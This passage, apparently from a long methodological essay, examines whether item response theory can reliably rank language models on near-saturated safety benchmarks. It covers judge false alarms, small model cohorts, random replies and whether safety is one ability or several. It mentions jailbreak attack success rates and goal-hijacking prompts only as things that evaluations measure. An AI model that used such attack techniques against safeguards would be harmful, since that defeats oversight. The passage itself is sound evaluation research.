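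Their main example of incoherence is a study that reported success rates of 0.89 for one attack and 0.31 for another on the same model. The study generated 392 replies per goal for the first attack and counted a success if the most harmful-looking reply passed the judge. For the second attack, it used a single final reply. To show the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain prompts to the 7B version of Llama 2 up to 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more random. At least one reply succeeded for 83 per cent of the prompts.

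Measurement can fail because of the prompts or the judge. One set of supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, but answering that helpfully is not a safety failure. Judges can also make different mistakes on different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each comply with half of the attacks, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of each model's replies correctly. Yet the measured attack success rates average 0.46 and 0.60, because the judge misses more successful attacks on the first model and raises more false alarms about the second.

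When safety scores are near 100 per cent, even a judge with a low error rate can raise more false alarms than there are real failures. Suppose two models each fail once in 1,000 prompts, and the judge catches both failures. If it also wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of the first model's safe replies and 1 per cent of the second's, it will on average report about 3 failures for the first and 11 for the second. An IRT model fitted to these verdicts would count the false alarms as failures when estimating ability.

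The models in Spagliardi and colleagues' Anthropic Red Team data all answered the same items, so the ranking does not compare one attempt with 392. Judge errors can still distort it, and they can also distort a check against a standard. If the judge catches only half of the real failures, no recorded failures on 1,000 prompts supports an upper bound of 0.6 per cent on the failure rate, not 0.3. Judges also may not apply the evaluator's standard. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) cites a test in which judges received altered definitions of safety. Applying those definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15 per cent of the verdicts, but the judges changed only 5 per cent on average.

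### Comparisons that people still have to make

Defenders of ranking can reply that people compare models whether or not the models pass. A company choosing between two models gets no help from learning that both meet the minimum. A developer wants to know if a new version is worse than the old one, even if it still passes. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely compare test results with those of earlier versions, and that regulators have begun to base their decisions mainly on such evaluations.

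This is a good reason to compare models, but it isn't by itself a reason to use theta. Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four replies per prompt. They reported how often each model failed and how severe the failures were without needing a latent scale.

Supporters of IRT have a better answer to the complaint about severity, because IRT does not have to reduce every reply to a pass or a failure. *Optimized questionnaire item selection for tracking the progression of motor symptoms* (2026), a study of Parkinson's disease, explains the graded response model, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969. An item has one discrimination but several thresholds, one for each step up the rating scale. The probability of a rating of k or higher is

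P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(theta − b_k)))

The probability of a rating of exactly k is the probability of k or higher minus the probability of k + 1 or higher. With only two ratings, there is one threshold, and the formula becomes the 2PL model, as *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) points out.

Suppose judges rate replies 0 for full harmful help, 1 for partial help and 2 for no help. For an invented item with a = 1 and thresholds at −4 and −2, the probabilities are:

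| Reply | Model with theta = 0 | Model with theta = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full help (0) | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Partial help (1) | 0.101 | 0.016 |
| No help (2) | 0.881 | 0.982 |

The graded model keeps information that a pass-or-fail score discards, but the severity of a failure barely changes its estimates near the ceiling. With 100 copies of this item and a standard normal prior, an AI model with a perfect record gets a theta of 1.93. One that gives partial help once gets 1.62, and one that gives full help once gets 1.61.

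This is because a model this able is very unlikely to fail at all. The effect of a rating k on the estimate is a(1 − P_k − P_{k+1}), where P_k is the probability of a rating of k or higher. At an ability of 2, partial help pulls the estimate down by 0.98 and full help by almost 1.00. At an ability of −3, partial help has no effect and full help pulls the estimate down by 0.73. Severity ratings therefore change the ability estimates of weak models much more than those of models a saturated test fails to separate. An evaluator who wants a weapons failure to count more than a mild one has to weight it explicitly by harm.

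The ratings also have to be sound. *Rating the Raters* (2026) analysed how language models rate text on scales for insult, violence and other features. Although the models mostly agreed, the estimated thresholds between neighbouring ratings were out of order for dehumanising language, violence and genocide, a sign that the models did not treat each step up the scale as more of the same thing. The graded response model assumes ordered thresholds, so fitting it to such ratings would not reveal the problem.

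## Is the separation larger than the measurement error?

On Anthropic Red Team, the 67 models with raw scores above 0.95 have estimated abilities from 1.19 to 6.06. Each estimate could have been different with new replies, another judge or another calibration cohort. Such changes matter little for a model that fails a hundred items, but two models near the ceiling may differ by only two or three failures, so any one of these changes can reverse their order.

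### How many levels a failure count can separate

The two ends of the range clearly differ, since 43 failures and one failure in 1,000 are about 6.5 standard errors apart. The models in between are harder to tell apart. The smallest count that differs from one failure by at least 1.96 standard errors, a common threshold for a real difference, is 7. Applying the same threshold from 7 gives 17, then 31 and 49. A score above 0.95 can correspond to any of 50 failure counts, but this test can separate only about five levels among them. Most of the 67 models therefore overlap with their neighbours even if the judge never makes a mistake.

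Comparing models item by item can separate them better than comparing totals, because all the models answered the same items. Suppose one model fails ten items and another fails three. If no item is on both lists, two equally safe models would split the 13 failures at least this unevenly about 9 per cent of the time. If the second model's three failures are all among the first model's ten, the models differ on seven items, all in the second model's favour. Equally safe models would produce a split this one-sided only 1.6 per cent of the time. The pattern of failures therefore holds information that the total lacks, as supporters of IRT argue, but an evaluator can use this part of it without estimating theta.

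### Random replies

A language model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters for IRT. They sent 315 harmful prompts, each in ten languages, to 16 models from five developers. They ran most of the models at several randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, for a total of 1.9 million replies.

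To decide how many replies they needed per prompt, Zhang and colleagues simulated data in which a single ability drove all the responses. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the pattern that accounts for the most variation in a table. That pattern accounted for 24 per cent of the variation with one reply per prompt, 73 per cent with ten, and more than 85 per cent with thirty.

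Simple averaging explains most of this improvement. If 24 parts of the variation are signal and 76 are noise, averaging ten replies reduces the noise to 7.6 parts, so the signal's share of the variation rises to 24/31.6, or 76 per cent. With thirty replies, that share would be about 90 per cent.

The 24 per cent describes individual cells of the table, while theta combines a whole row of them, so the figure does not imply that an ability estimate from single replies is mostly noise. Noisy cells affect the item parameters more than theta, because an item's discrimination depends on exactly which models failed it.

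The existing safety tables have one pass or fail per cell, so they can't show how often a verdict would change if the test were repeated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected replies again from 16 endpoints, the online addresses through which companies serve models, to measure the randomness that remains at zero temperature. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests scored by a classifier, the median endpoint got a different verdict on 2.8 per cent of the items. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, the figure was 25 per cent. TruthfulQA's judge measures how similar an answer is to reference answers and applies a cut-off, so a small change of wording can turn a pass into a failure.

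Even the lower figure cannot be applied to saturated models. A model that fails three items in 1,000 in each of two runs can differ between the runs on at most six items, or 0.6 per cent, even if no failure recurs. Low self-disagreement is therefore guaranteed near the ceiling and is not evidence of reliability. An evaluator needs to know how many of the failures recur.

Suppose model F always fails the same three prompts and passes the rest, while model G fails each of 30 borderline prompts 10 per cent of the time. Both average three failures per run, but G has at most one failure in about 18 per cent of runs and five or more in another 18 per cent. A single run could easily put G well above or well below F. Averaging ten replies per prompt reduces the standard deviation of G's failure count from 1.6 to 0.5.

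Zhang and colleagues also report a result that favours theta. Two configurations of the same model, differing only in their randomness settings, differed in theta by 0.044 on average. Configurations of different models with failure rates within one percentage point of each other differed by 0.465, more than ten times as much and far more than the settings could explain. However, theta in this study measures a model's ability in English, while the failure rate is an average over ten languages. Two models with the same average failure rate can therefore differ in theta simply because one does worse in English and better in the other languages.

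A model can also change while its name stays the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one endpoint's TruthfulQA verdicts changed on 33.6 per cent of items over two months, when resampling alone would have changed about 2 per cent. A leaderboard that collects results over many months may therefore rank a model that has since changed.

### Errors by the judge

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the judge. Two of them checked 300 of its verdicts on whether a reply was safe; one agreed with 93.2 per cent and the other with 96.6 per cent. This is good agreement by the standards of the field, but the disagreement rate of 3.4 to 6.8 per cent is larger than the 2.3 per cent failure rate of the safest configuration in the study.

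When safety scores are near 100 per cent, false alarms are the main danger, and a check of 300 replies is too small to rule out a damaging rate. Even if the judge raised no false alarms on 300 safe replies, the 95 per cent upper bound on its false-alarm rate would be about 1 per cent.

At that rate, if a model truly fails 3 items in 1,000, the judge will flag about 10 of the 997 safe replies as failures. If it also catches all three real failures, about 10 of the 13 recorded failures are false.

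The table shows how this affects theta on an invented test of 1,000 items, all with a = 1 and b = −2. The estimates use a standard normal prior and the average number of false alarms.

| True failures | Theta with a perfect judge | Theta with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.42 | 2.31 |
| 3 | 3.09 | 2.17 |
| 43 | 1.08 | 0.87 |

The false alarms lower the estimates for the two best models by about one unit, roughly three times the true gap between them, and shrink the estimated gap from 0.32 to 0.13. In raw scores, the difference between one and three true failures falls from 1.0 standard errors to 0.4. The difference between one and 43 true failures remains clear, falling from 6.5 standard errors to 5.3.

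A false-alarm rate that is the same for all models brings the top-ranked models closer together, so it cannot have produced the wide spread on Anthropic Red Team. Rates that differ between models, as in the earlier example of two equally safe models, could have contributed to the spread. For example, a judge might often misread refusals from one developer's models as unsafe because they include a paragraph of general information.

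The 1 per cent false-alarm rate is also too high for the best models on Anthropic Red Team. A model with one recorded failure in 1,000 replies had at most one false alarm, so the false-alarm rate for its replies is below about 0.5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. We don't have a similar limit for a model with 20 recorded failures, because all 20 could be real or half of them could be false.

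Changing the judge gives an idea of the size of the problem. Zhang and colleagues had two other models grade the replies of three configurations again. The table gives the failure rates according to GPT-5.2 and then according to the new judge. (The GPT-5.2 rates differ slightly between the two comparisons.)

| Model | GPT-5.2, then Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2, then Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 2.79%, then 1.95% | 2.84%, then 3.60% |
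| GPT-4o mini | 6.45%, then 7.77% | 6.60%, then 9.74% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 28.09%, then 27.03% | 28.82%, then 32.65% |

Zhang and colleagues call these shifts small, and most of them are small in percentage points. All three judges also ranked the models in the same order. But DeepSeek's failure rate was almost twice as high with Claude as the judge as with Gemini, a difference of 0.63 in log-odds. Gemini was also more lenient than GPT-5.2 on DeepSeek but stricter on GPT-4o mini, and shifts in opposite directions like these could reverse the order of two models with scores near 100 per cent.

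The 2PL has no term for a judge's mistakes. Its curve rises all the way to 1, so a failure by a very able model on an easy item is almost impossible under the 2PL, and the estimate of theta drops sharply when one occurs. A four-parameter model adds a lower and an upper limit to the probability of a pass. Land and Bikel (2026) use one in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* to find wrongly labelled questions. They explain that the upper limit was meant for accidental mistakes by able people, but it could account equally well for a judge's false alarms.

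Suppose a model with an ability of 3 is recorded as failing an item with a = 1 and b = −2. Under the 2PL, the failure pulls the ability estimate down with a force of 0.99. If the probability of a pass is capped at 0.99, the force falls to 0.40, because the formula allows for a false alarm. At an ability of 4, the force is 1.00 without the cap and 0.20 with it.

The extra parameters are hard to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried the four-parameter model on all eight of their benchmarks, and it never beat the 2PL. On several benchmarks the fitting procedure failed to find the best solution, which they attribute to estimating up to 5,000 parameters from only about 170 models. They found some support for a lower limit on HarmBench, perhaps because a lenient judge passes some unsafe replies. It would be simpler to estimate one false-alarm rate for the whole judge from a large hand-checked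 sample of safe replies and use that rate to fix the upper limit.

### Weights from a small cohort

A model's theta comes from its row of the table, which may have thousands of cells, but an item's discrimination comes from a column with only one cell per model. Adding items therefore does little to make the discrimination estimates more precise, which requires more models.

Each item in a saturated test also has very few failures. If 76 of 77 models pass an item, its discrimination depends on which model failed. The item appears to separate models well if that model is the weakest of the cohort, but appears to be noise if it is one of the strongest. One unlucky reply or false alarm can therefore make an item that appeared to separate models well look like noise. Spagliardi and colleagues drop items with a response variance of 0.01 or less when they select items for short tests. With 77 models,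 this removes only the items on which all models agree, because a single failure already gives a variance of 0.013.

In the split-half check by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the most discriminating items on AdvBench and HarmBench lost about a quarter to a third of their discrimination, even with priors. Some loss is inevitable, because the items with the highest estimates tend to include those whose estimates were too high by chance. The loss is still relevant to Spagliardi and colleagues' study, because its cohort of 77 models is about the size of one of those halves.

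*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, warns that ability gaps between models with equal accuracy are easy to misinterpret. Such a gap is only as reliable as the item discriminations used to calculate it. In the earlier worked example, model A led model B by 0.25 only because B's two failures were on items with a = 2 instead of a = 1. The gap would shrink to 0.15 if the true discrimination of those items were 1.4, which is 30 per cent lower, and would disappear if it were 1.

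Guidance from human testing suggests that a reliable fit needs several hundred models. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) cites work in which item parameters became more accurate above 500 test-takers. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gives at least 200 as the classical recommendation for a stable 2PL fit, but used 15 models. The fitting procedure did not converge, and the estimated abilities ran from −15.9 to 11.1, yet the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.986 with the original one.

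That failure is a useful warning because Spagliardi and colleagues also report a wide spread of abilities and a nearly unchanged order. Their priors make such a breakdown much less likely, but these two results together do not show that the distances between the models are well measured.

Other studies have had good results with very few models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) concludes that 12 models are enough for stable estimates of difficulty. The models came from evenly spaced bands of a capability ranking, with extra ones at the top and bottom. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) fitted an IRT model to 17 language models that graded students' answers, then simulated data with known parameters. In the simulation, the estimated abilities correlated with the true ones at 0.998 and 0.999.

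These successes do not extend to scores near 100 per cent. Difficulty is easier to estimate than discrimination, and the 17 graders covered a broad range of ability, whereas 67 of the 77 models on Anthropic Red Team are at one end of the scale.

Jiang and colleagues took item parameters and ability distributions from six common benchmarks, simulated tables of responses under three IRT models, and compared four estimation methods in 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled up could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when the abilities did not follow a bell curve. So even a large cohort can give unreliable estimates if its models cluster near the ceiling.

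The choice of software may also matter. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) compared several programs on simulated data. A package using stochastic variational inference, the kind of method Spagliardi and colleagues used, was substantially less accurate than the others. A classical program failed to converge on four of six large capability benchmarks. Qu and colleagues were promoting their own method, but both problems match what Jiang and colleagues found.

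A cohort can also provide less independent evidence than its size suggests, because closely related models tend to fail the same items. Of the 192 models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, 36 come from Alibaba's Qwen family. Land and Bikel limited this problem by choosing 114 models whose patterns of correct answers all had pairwise correlations below 0.8. Capability studies can draw on much larger cohorts. *metabench* used more than 5,000 records of language models, according to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*.

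Zhang and colleagues refitted their IRT model to 16 base models instead of all 61 configurations. No model moved by more than one place in the ranking, but the ability estimates (theta) changed by an average of 0.58. This is a reason to trust a well-supported ranking more than a claim stated in units of theta.

### The evidence that theta can separate models

The best evidence that ability estimates are precise also comes from Zhang and colleagues. They split their data into halves, estimated theta from each, and found a correlation of 0.995 between the two sets of estimates. For this cohort, the ranking depends very little on which half of the data is used.

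A correlation depends on the size of the errors relative to the spread of the models, and here the spread was wide. Failure rates ranged from 2.3 to 28.1 per cent, and theta had a standard deviation of about 0.70, so a correlation of 0.995 implies a typical error of about 0.05 in each half. Errors of the same size would reduce the correlation to about 0.80 among models whose true abilities had a standard deviation of only 0.1, and to about 0.50 if the standard deviation were 0.05.

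The errors would also be larger for saturated models because they produce far fewer failures. Each configuration in the study gave about 31,500 replies, and even the safest one failed roughly 720 times. On Anthropic Red Team, no model scoring above 0.95 failed more than 49 times, and the best failed once.

One practical remedy is to collect several replies to each item. With ten replies to each of 1,000 items, a model that fails 0.3 per cent of the time would produce about 30 failures instead of three. If the replies varied independently, the uncertainty in its failure rate would fall from about 58 to 18 per cent of that rate. However, the extra replies only make the measurement more precise for these 1,000 prompts, and the failure rate might differ on others.

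Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared all 8,911 pairs of their 134 models. In 99.5 per cent of pairs, a 40-item test could tell the two models apart on at least one of the eight benchmarks. Of the other 41 pairs, 24 were versions or sizes of a model from the same company, and 17 combined models from different companies. The two models in these 41 pairs still got different verdicts on a median of 1,052 items, and every pair in the cohort differed on at least 284.

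The result is impressive for its purpose, which was to check which model is behind an endpoint, but it is weaker evidence of which model is safer. The eight benchmarks include tests of truthfulness and over-refusal, so two models that refuse harmful requests equally well count as separated if one of them also refuses more harmless questions. Each pair also had eight chances to differ. If a test wrongly separated identical models 5 per cent of the time, eight independent tests would separate them at least once 34 per cent of the time. The cohort also ranges from models with a billion parameters to about a trillion, so many of the pairs were easy to tell apart.

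### A test confined to saturated models

The split-half correlation and the comparison of pairs both include models below the ceiling. The closest existing result for models at the ceiling comes from Spagliardi and colleagues' experiment with random subsets of items. With 260 items from Anthropic Red Team, raw scores reproduced the full-test order better than theta did. They ranked ten held-out models at a time, of which eight or nine would usually be saturated. But the 260 items were part of the full test, so any lucky pass or false alarm among them affected both the short-test and full-test orders. The experiment therefore shows how well a short test reproduces one run, and a second run might produce another order.

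A decisive test would use only the models above 0.95 on one benchmark. An evaluator would randomly divide the items into two halves, rank the models by theta on each half, and correlate the two rankings. The item parameters should come from other models, so that the models being ranked do not influence their own weights. Repeating this over many random divisions would show how stable the ranking is. The evaluator would then repeat the test with plain failure counts. If theta gave the higher correlation, the weights would be adding reliable information; otherwise, the failure count would be enough.

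The test would be stricter if one of the halves used fresh replies and a second judge. If the same judge scores both halves and consistently misclassifies one model's refusals, that model's rank falls in both, which inflates the correlation.

Suppose the saturated models' true failure rates are spread evenly from 1 to 43 per 1,000 items. If random variation were the only source of error, failure counts from two halves of 500 items each would correlate at about 0.77. Among models with 1 to 10 failures per 1,000, the correlation would be only about 0.38. On these assumptions, failure counts could sort saturated models into rough groups but could not reliably order the best of them. Theta would need a correlation between halves above 0.38 to be of much use for those models.

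Each ability estimate also needs an interval, and the usual standard-error formula may make it too narrow at the very top. With a standard normal prior, an estimate of 6.06 means that expected failures, weighted by item discrimination, exceed observed ones by 6.06. If discriminations are around 1 and the model failed one item, a model of that ability would be expected to fail about seven. The formula counts those seven expected failures as information and gives a standard error of about 0.35. But a model with that ability would fail one item or none in fewer than 1 per cent of runs, so the estimate mainly reflects the prior. An evaluator could get a more realistic interval by refitting the whole statistical model to resampled items, replies and cohorts under several priors, and recording how often each pair of saturated models changes order.

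## Is there one safety ability or several?

Even a precise theta can mislead if the test items measure different things. Suppose a test has 50 harmful requests and 50 factual questions that invite a popular wrong answer. One model refuses every harmful request but gets 20 questions wrong, while another answers every question truthfully but helps with 20 harmful requests. If all items have the same discrimination, both models get the same theta, and a reader who sees only theta can't tell which one helps with harmful requests.

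The same problem affects a ranking recovered from a saturated test. If the items all measure one trait, a model with a theta of 6 has more of that trait than a model with a theta of 4, measurement error aside. If they measure several, the first model may rank higher because it is better at something the reader doesn't care about.

### How researchers look for hidden abilities

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between benchmark scores. A benchmark's loading is its correlation with a factor. If a single factor explains all the correlations between benchmarks, the correlation between any two equals the product of their loadings, so benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. Suppose two more benchmarks correlate at 0.5 with each other but at zero with the first two. No set of loadings on one factor can produce this pattern, so the analyst needs a second factor.

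Analysts decide how many factors to keep by looking at the eigenvalues of the correlation table. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation one pattern in the scores accounts for. Random data also produce a few large eigenvalues, so Horn's parallel analysis keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed those from random data of the same size.

Multidimensional IRT works directly on the passes and failures. It gives each model several abilities and each item a discrimination for each of them. With two abilities, the formula is

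P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁·theta₁ + a₂·theta₂ + d)))

Here d sets how easy the item is. If a₂ is zero, the item depends only on the first ability, and the formula reduces to the 2PL with d = −ab. Otherwise, a high value of one ability can make up for a low value of the other.

With either method, the analyst has to name the dimensions after seeing which items depend on each, and can often rotate the axes without changing any prediction.

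### Eight benchmarks, two or three abilities

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have run the largest study of this question for safety tests. They sent 5,255 items from eight benchmarks to as many as 192 chat models and kept the 5,067 items with usable, varied results. For the structural analysis, they used the 134 models with a valid verdict on every remaining item. They fitted a 2PL to each benchmark separately, which gave each model eight ability estimates, and then applied factor analysis to those estimates.

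One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance, two explained 69 per cent and three explained 77 per cent. The three-factor solution groups the benchmarks as follows.

| Factor | Benchmark | What scores 1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing | Language model |
| | SORRY-Bench | Refusing | Fine-tuned language model |
| | Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing | Language model |
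| | OR-Bench-Hard (opposite end) | Answering a harmless request | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Similarity to reference answers |
| | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing | Text match |
| | Health-ORSC | Handling a health request safely | Text match |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench abilities correlate at 0.89, so the two tests rank models similarly. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, between −0.67 and −0.77. Refusal strictness is almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01) but correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm. Ability on the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which disguises harmful requests in literary styles, correlates at −0.56 with ability on TruthfulQA.

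The evidence for exactly three factors is weaker than the evidence against a single factor. The CFI, a common index of fit, was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three, and analysts usually want at least 0.95. The RMSEA, another index, should be below 0.06 for a close fit, but it was 0.32 with one factor and never fell to 0.06 with any number of factors. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors, while another kept two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore treat "at least two" as their robust conclusion and say they cannot cleanly decide between two and three.

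They also fitted multidimensional IRT to the individual items. The table shows how well each version predicted the responses of models left out of the fit (higher is better) and the BIC, which penalises extra parameters (lower is better).

| Abilities | Held-out log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −281,521 | 582,104 |
| 2 | −266,803 | 570,869 |
| 3 | −260,009 | 573,025 |
| 4 | −257,724 | 582,976 |

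The model with two abilities has the best BIC, and prediction keeps improving up to four abilities, though by less each time. The evidence against a single ability is very strong, but it is summed over about 677,000 responses, and the second and third abilities change the prediction for an average item only slightly. The geometric mean probability that the fitted model gave to the observed responses was 0.66 with one ability, 0.67 with two and 0.68 with three.

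The names of the last two factors call for caution because each factor rests on only two benchmarks. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both consist of harmful requests, but Do-Not-Answer groups with a test of truthfulness and AdvBench with a test on health, even though many AdvBench requests are as direct as those in HarmBench. The scoring methods may be one reason. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored by text match, and no benchmark outside the refusal group uses a language model as its judge. If text matching misclassifies one developer's usual way of refusing, that developer's models will lose points on both tests, and the scores will correlate for a reason unrelated to contextual harm. Rescoring all the replies with a single judge and repeating the factor analysis would show how much of the structure remains.

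### Safety and general reasoning

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) also finds two dimensions, but different ones. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, fitted multidimensional IRT to the results of 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Six benchmarks test general reasoning and ten come from a safety suite. Although the method had no information about which type each benchmark was, it produced one dimension that matched the reasoning benchmarks and another that matched most of the safety benchmarks. Both reappeared when Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch.

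The table gives the correlations for five of the safety benchmarks. A positive number here means that models with higher scores are further towards the safe end. Ai2 publishes the safety column with the opposite signs (HarmBench, for instance, has −0.90), probably because a latent dimension has no natural direction. Reversing every ability and every discrimination leaves all predictions unchanged.

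| Benchmark | Correlation with general reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | −0.21 |

BBQ is a test of social bias that many evaluators count as a safety benchmark, but its scores vary almost entirely with reasoning ability. One question describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber. To avoid the stereotype about age, a model has to keep track of who is who and use only the evidence in the text. Suppose such an item has a discrimination of 1.5 for reasoning and 0.5 for safety, with d = 0. A model with a reasoning ability of 1 and a safety ability of −1 would pass it 73 per cent of the time. A model with those abilities swapped would pass 27 per cent of the time, so a ranking based on items like this one would put the less safe model first.

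WMDP counts wrong answers as safe, and models score lower on it as their reasoning improves. This supports the suspicion that a high theta on its biology part, WMDP-Bio, often reflects ignorance rather than restraint.

ToxiGen has an average score of 92 per cent and correlates weakly with both dimensions. When scores are this close to 100 per cent, measurement error makes up more of the differences between them, which lowers every correlation. The weak correlations therefore don't show that ToxiGen measures a third ability.

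The choice of benchmarks largely determined which dimensions could appear, and Ai2 warns that a different mix of tests could reveal others. A reasoning dimension was likely to emerge because the set had six reasoning benchmarks, and a truthfulness dimension was unlikely because the set left out TruthfulQA. The three-factor study had no reasoning benchmarks, so its truthfulness factor could partly reflect general capability. Ai2's models also all date from March 2025 or earlier.

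### Several abilities within HarmBench

A single benchmark can also mix abilities. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asked whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests explained scores on the Stanford leaderboard, the source of most of the data in Spagliardi and colleagues' study. They could test only one of the four suitable datasets, HarmBench. On the other three, including Anthropic Red Team and SimpleSafetyTests, the 81 models passed between 92 and 94 per cent of items on average, which left too little variation to test.

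HarmBench has three kinds of item: 199 direct requests in this analysis, 99 requests that come with a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several IRT models to the rest and compared their predictions. A model with a separate ability for each kind of item predicted the hidden responses better than any model with one ability. The typical probability it gave to the actual response was about 0.77, compared with 0.72 for the best single-ability model. (The one-ability 2PL did much worse, at about 0.63. But the simpler 1PL reached 0.72, so the poor result probably reflects a bad fit more than a missing dimension.)

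The copyright items differ most from the rest. Abilities on direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, whereas copyright ability correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues think this is because reproducing a text depends mainly on whether the model memorised it. Ai2 also found that the copyright items were much less tied to safety than the rest of HarmBench. Without these items, two abilities still predicted better than one in all five trials, but the typical probability rose only from 0.75 to 0.76. Most of the problem therefore seems to come from the copyright items, which evaluators could score separately.

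Mixing the items can also distort comparisons between developers. Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on overall HarmBench ability. If only that ability mattered, matched models would pass each item equally often, but the two developers' models still differed on 13 of the 398 items. When they instead matched the models on a separate ability for each kind of item, the models differed on only one item. This drop does not prove that mixing caused the original differences, because the groups are small and matching on an ability estimated from fewer items can hide a real difference between developers on those items.

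The finding matters for the top of the HarmBench ranking. A model that scores above 0.95 fails fewer than 20 items, and a quarter of the test is about copyright. Two such models could have quite different ability estimates mainly because one recites more lyrics.

### The evidence for a single ability

Zhang and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion. They checked whether a single ability was enough before fitting IRT to models' replies in ten languages. Their main dataset, MultiJail, covers 18 categories of harm, from theft to self-harm. They had decided to accept a single ability if the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix was more than 3 times the second, and it was 7.37 times the second. Models that refused one type of harmful request generally refused the others too.

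They then looked at what the single ability left unexplained. If models had a separate ability for weapons, for example, a model that did unexpectedly well on one weapons prompt should also do unexpectedly well on the others. The leftover correlations averaged 0.027 within categories and 0.004 between them, both well below 0.2, a common threshold for concern.

Research on the internals of language models gives some support to the idea of a single safety ability. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Arditi and colleagues in which a single direction in a model's internal activity controlled much of its refusal behaviour. Later studies have also found secondary directions. Even if each model has only one refusal mechanism, models could still differ along more than one dimension, because developers can train that mechanism to respond to different things.

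The evidence for a single ability was weaker on a second dataset, XSafety, where the ratio was 3.31, compared with 7.37 on MultiJail. Zhang and colleagues call the XSafety result borderline. They collected only one reply per prompt for XSafety, against ten for MultiJail, so part of the difference may be noise. XSafety may also cover a wider range of behaviour, because it includes tasks such as goal hijacking, which uses prompts designed to divert the model from its original instructions.

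### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict less than they seem to, because MultiJail contains only requests that its designers regarded as harmful, so refusal is always the safe reply. A dataset like this cannot reveal a separate ability for telling the truth or for reproducing song lyrics. The studies largely agree where they overlap. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench also consist of harmful requests, and abilities on them correlate at 0.89. The exceptions are AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer, which use other kinds of judge, while Zhang and colleagues used one judge throughout.

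The choice of models also matters, because a small group of weak models can make unrelated abilities look like one. Of the 61 configurations in the MultiJail study, eight are versions of Grok without reasoning, which gave unsafe replies to 35.4 per cent of the English prompts. Suppose refusals about theft and refusals about self-harm are uncorrelated within a group of 53 models and within another group of eight, but the eight average three standard deviations lower on both. Across all 61 models, the correlation would be about 0.51.

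Such a gap is a real difference in safety, and one number can reasonably summarise it. But the gap reveals little about how the other 53 models differ from each other, which is what matters for a ranking at the ceiling. One ability can explain most of the differences in a mixed set of models but little of the order among the safest. For example, suppose each model's level on a type of harm is the sum of a general tendency, with a standard deviation of 1, and a tendency specific to that harm, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Scores on two types of harm then correlate at 0.80. Among very safe models whose general tendency has a standard deviation of only 0.3, the correlation falls to 0.26.

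*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that these patterns are unstable in small sets of models. It compares benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools. Two of the benchmarks appeared to trade off across seven models, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. Removing a single developer's models from the full set gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the developer.

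Counting the abilities a test measures is hardest on saturated tests, where it is also most needed. If two items each have one failure among 77 models, their correlation can only be 1, if the same model failed both, or −0.013, if different models did. Differences in difficulty also limit the correlation. Suppose 99 per cent of models pass one item and 67 per cent pass another. Even if every model that fails the easy item also fails the hard one, as a single ability would predict, the correlation is only 0.14. Low correlations on a saturated test therefore do not show that it measures several abilities. Nor can we conclude that Anthropic Red Team measures a single ability from its wide range of theta.

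### The strictest models may be at the top

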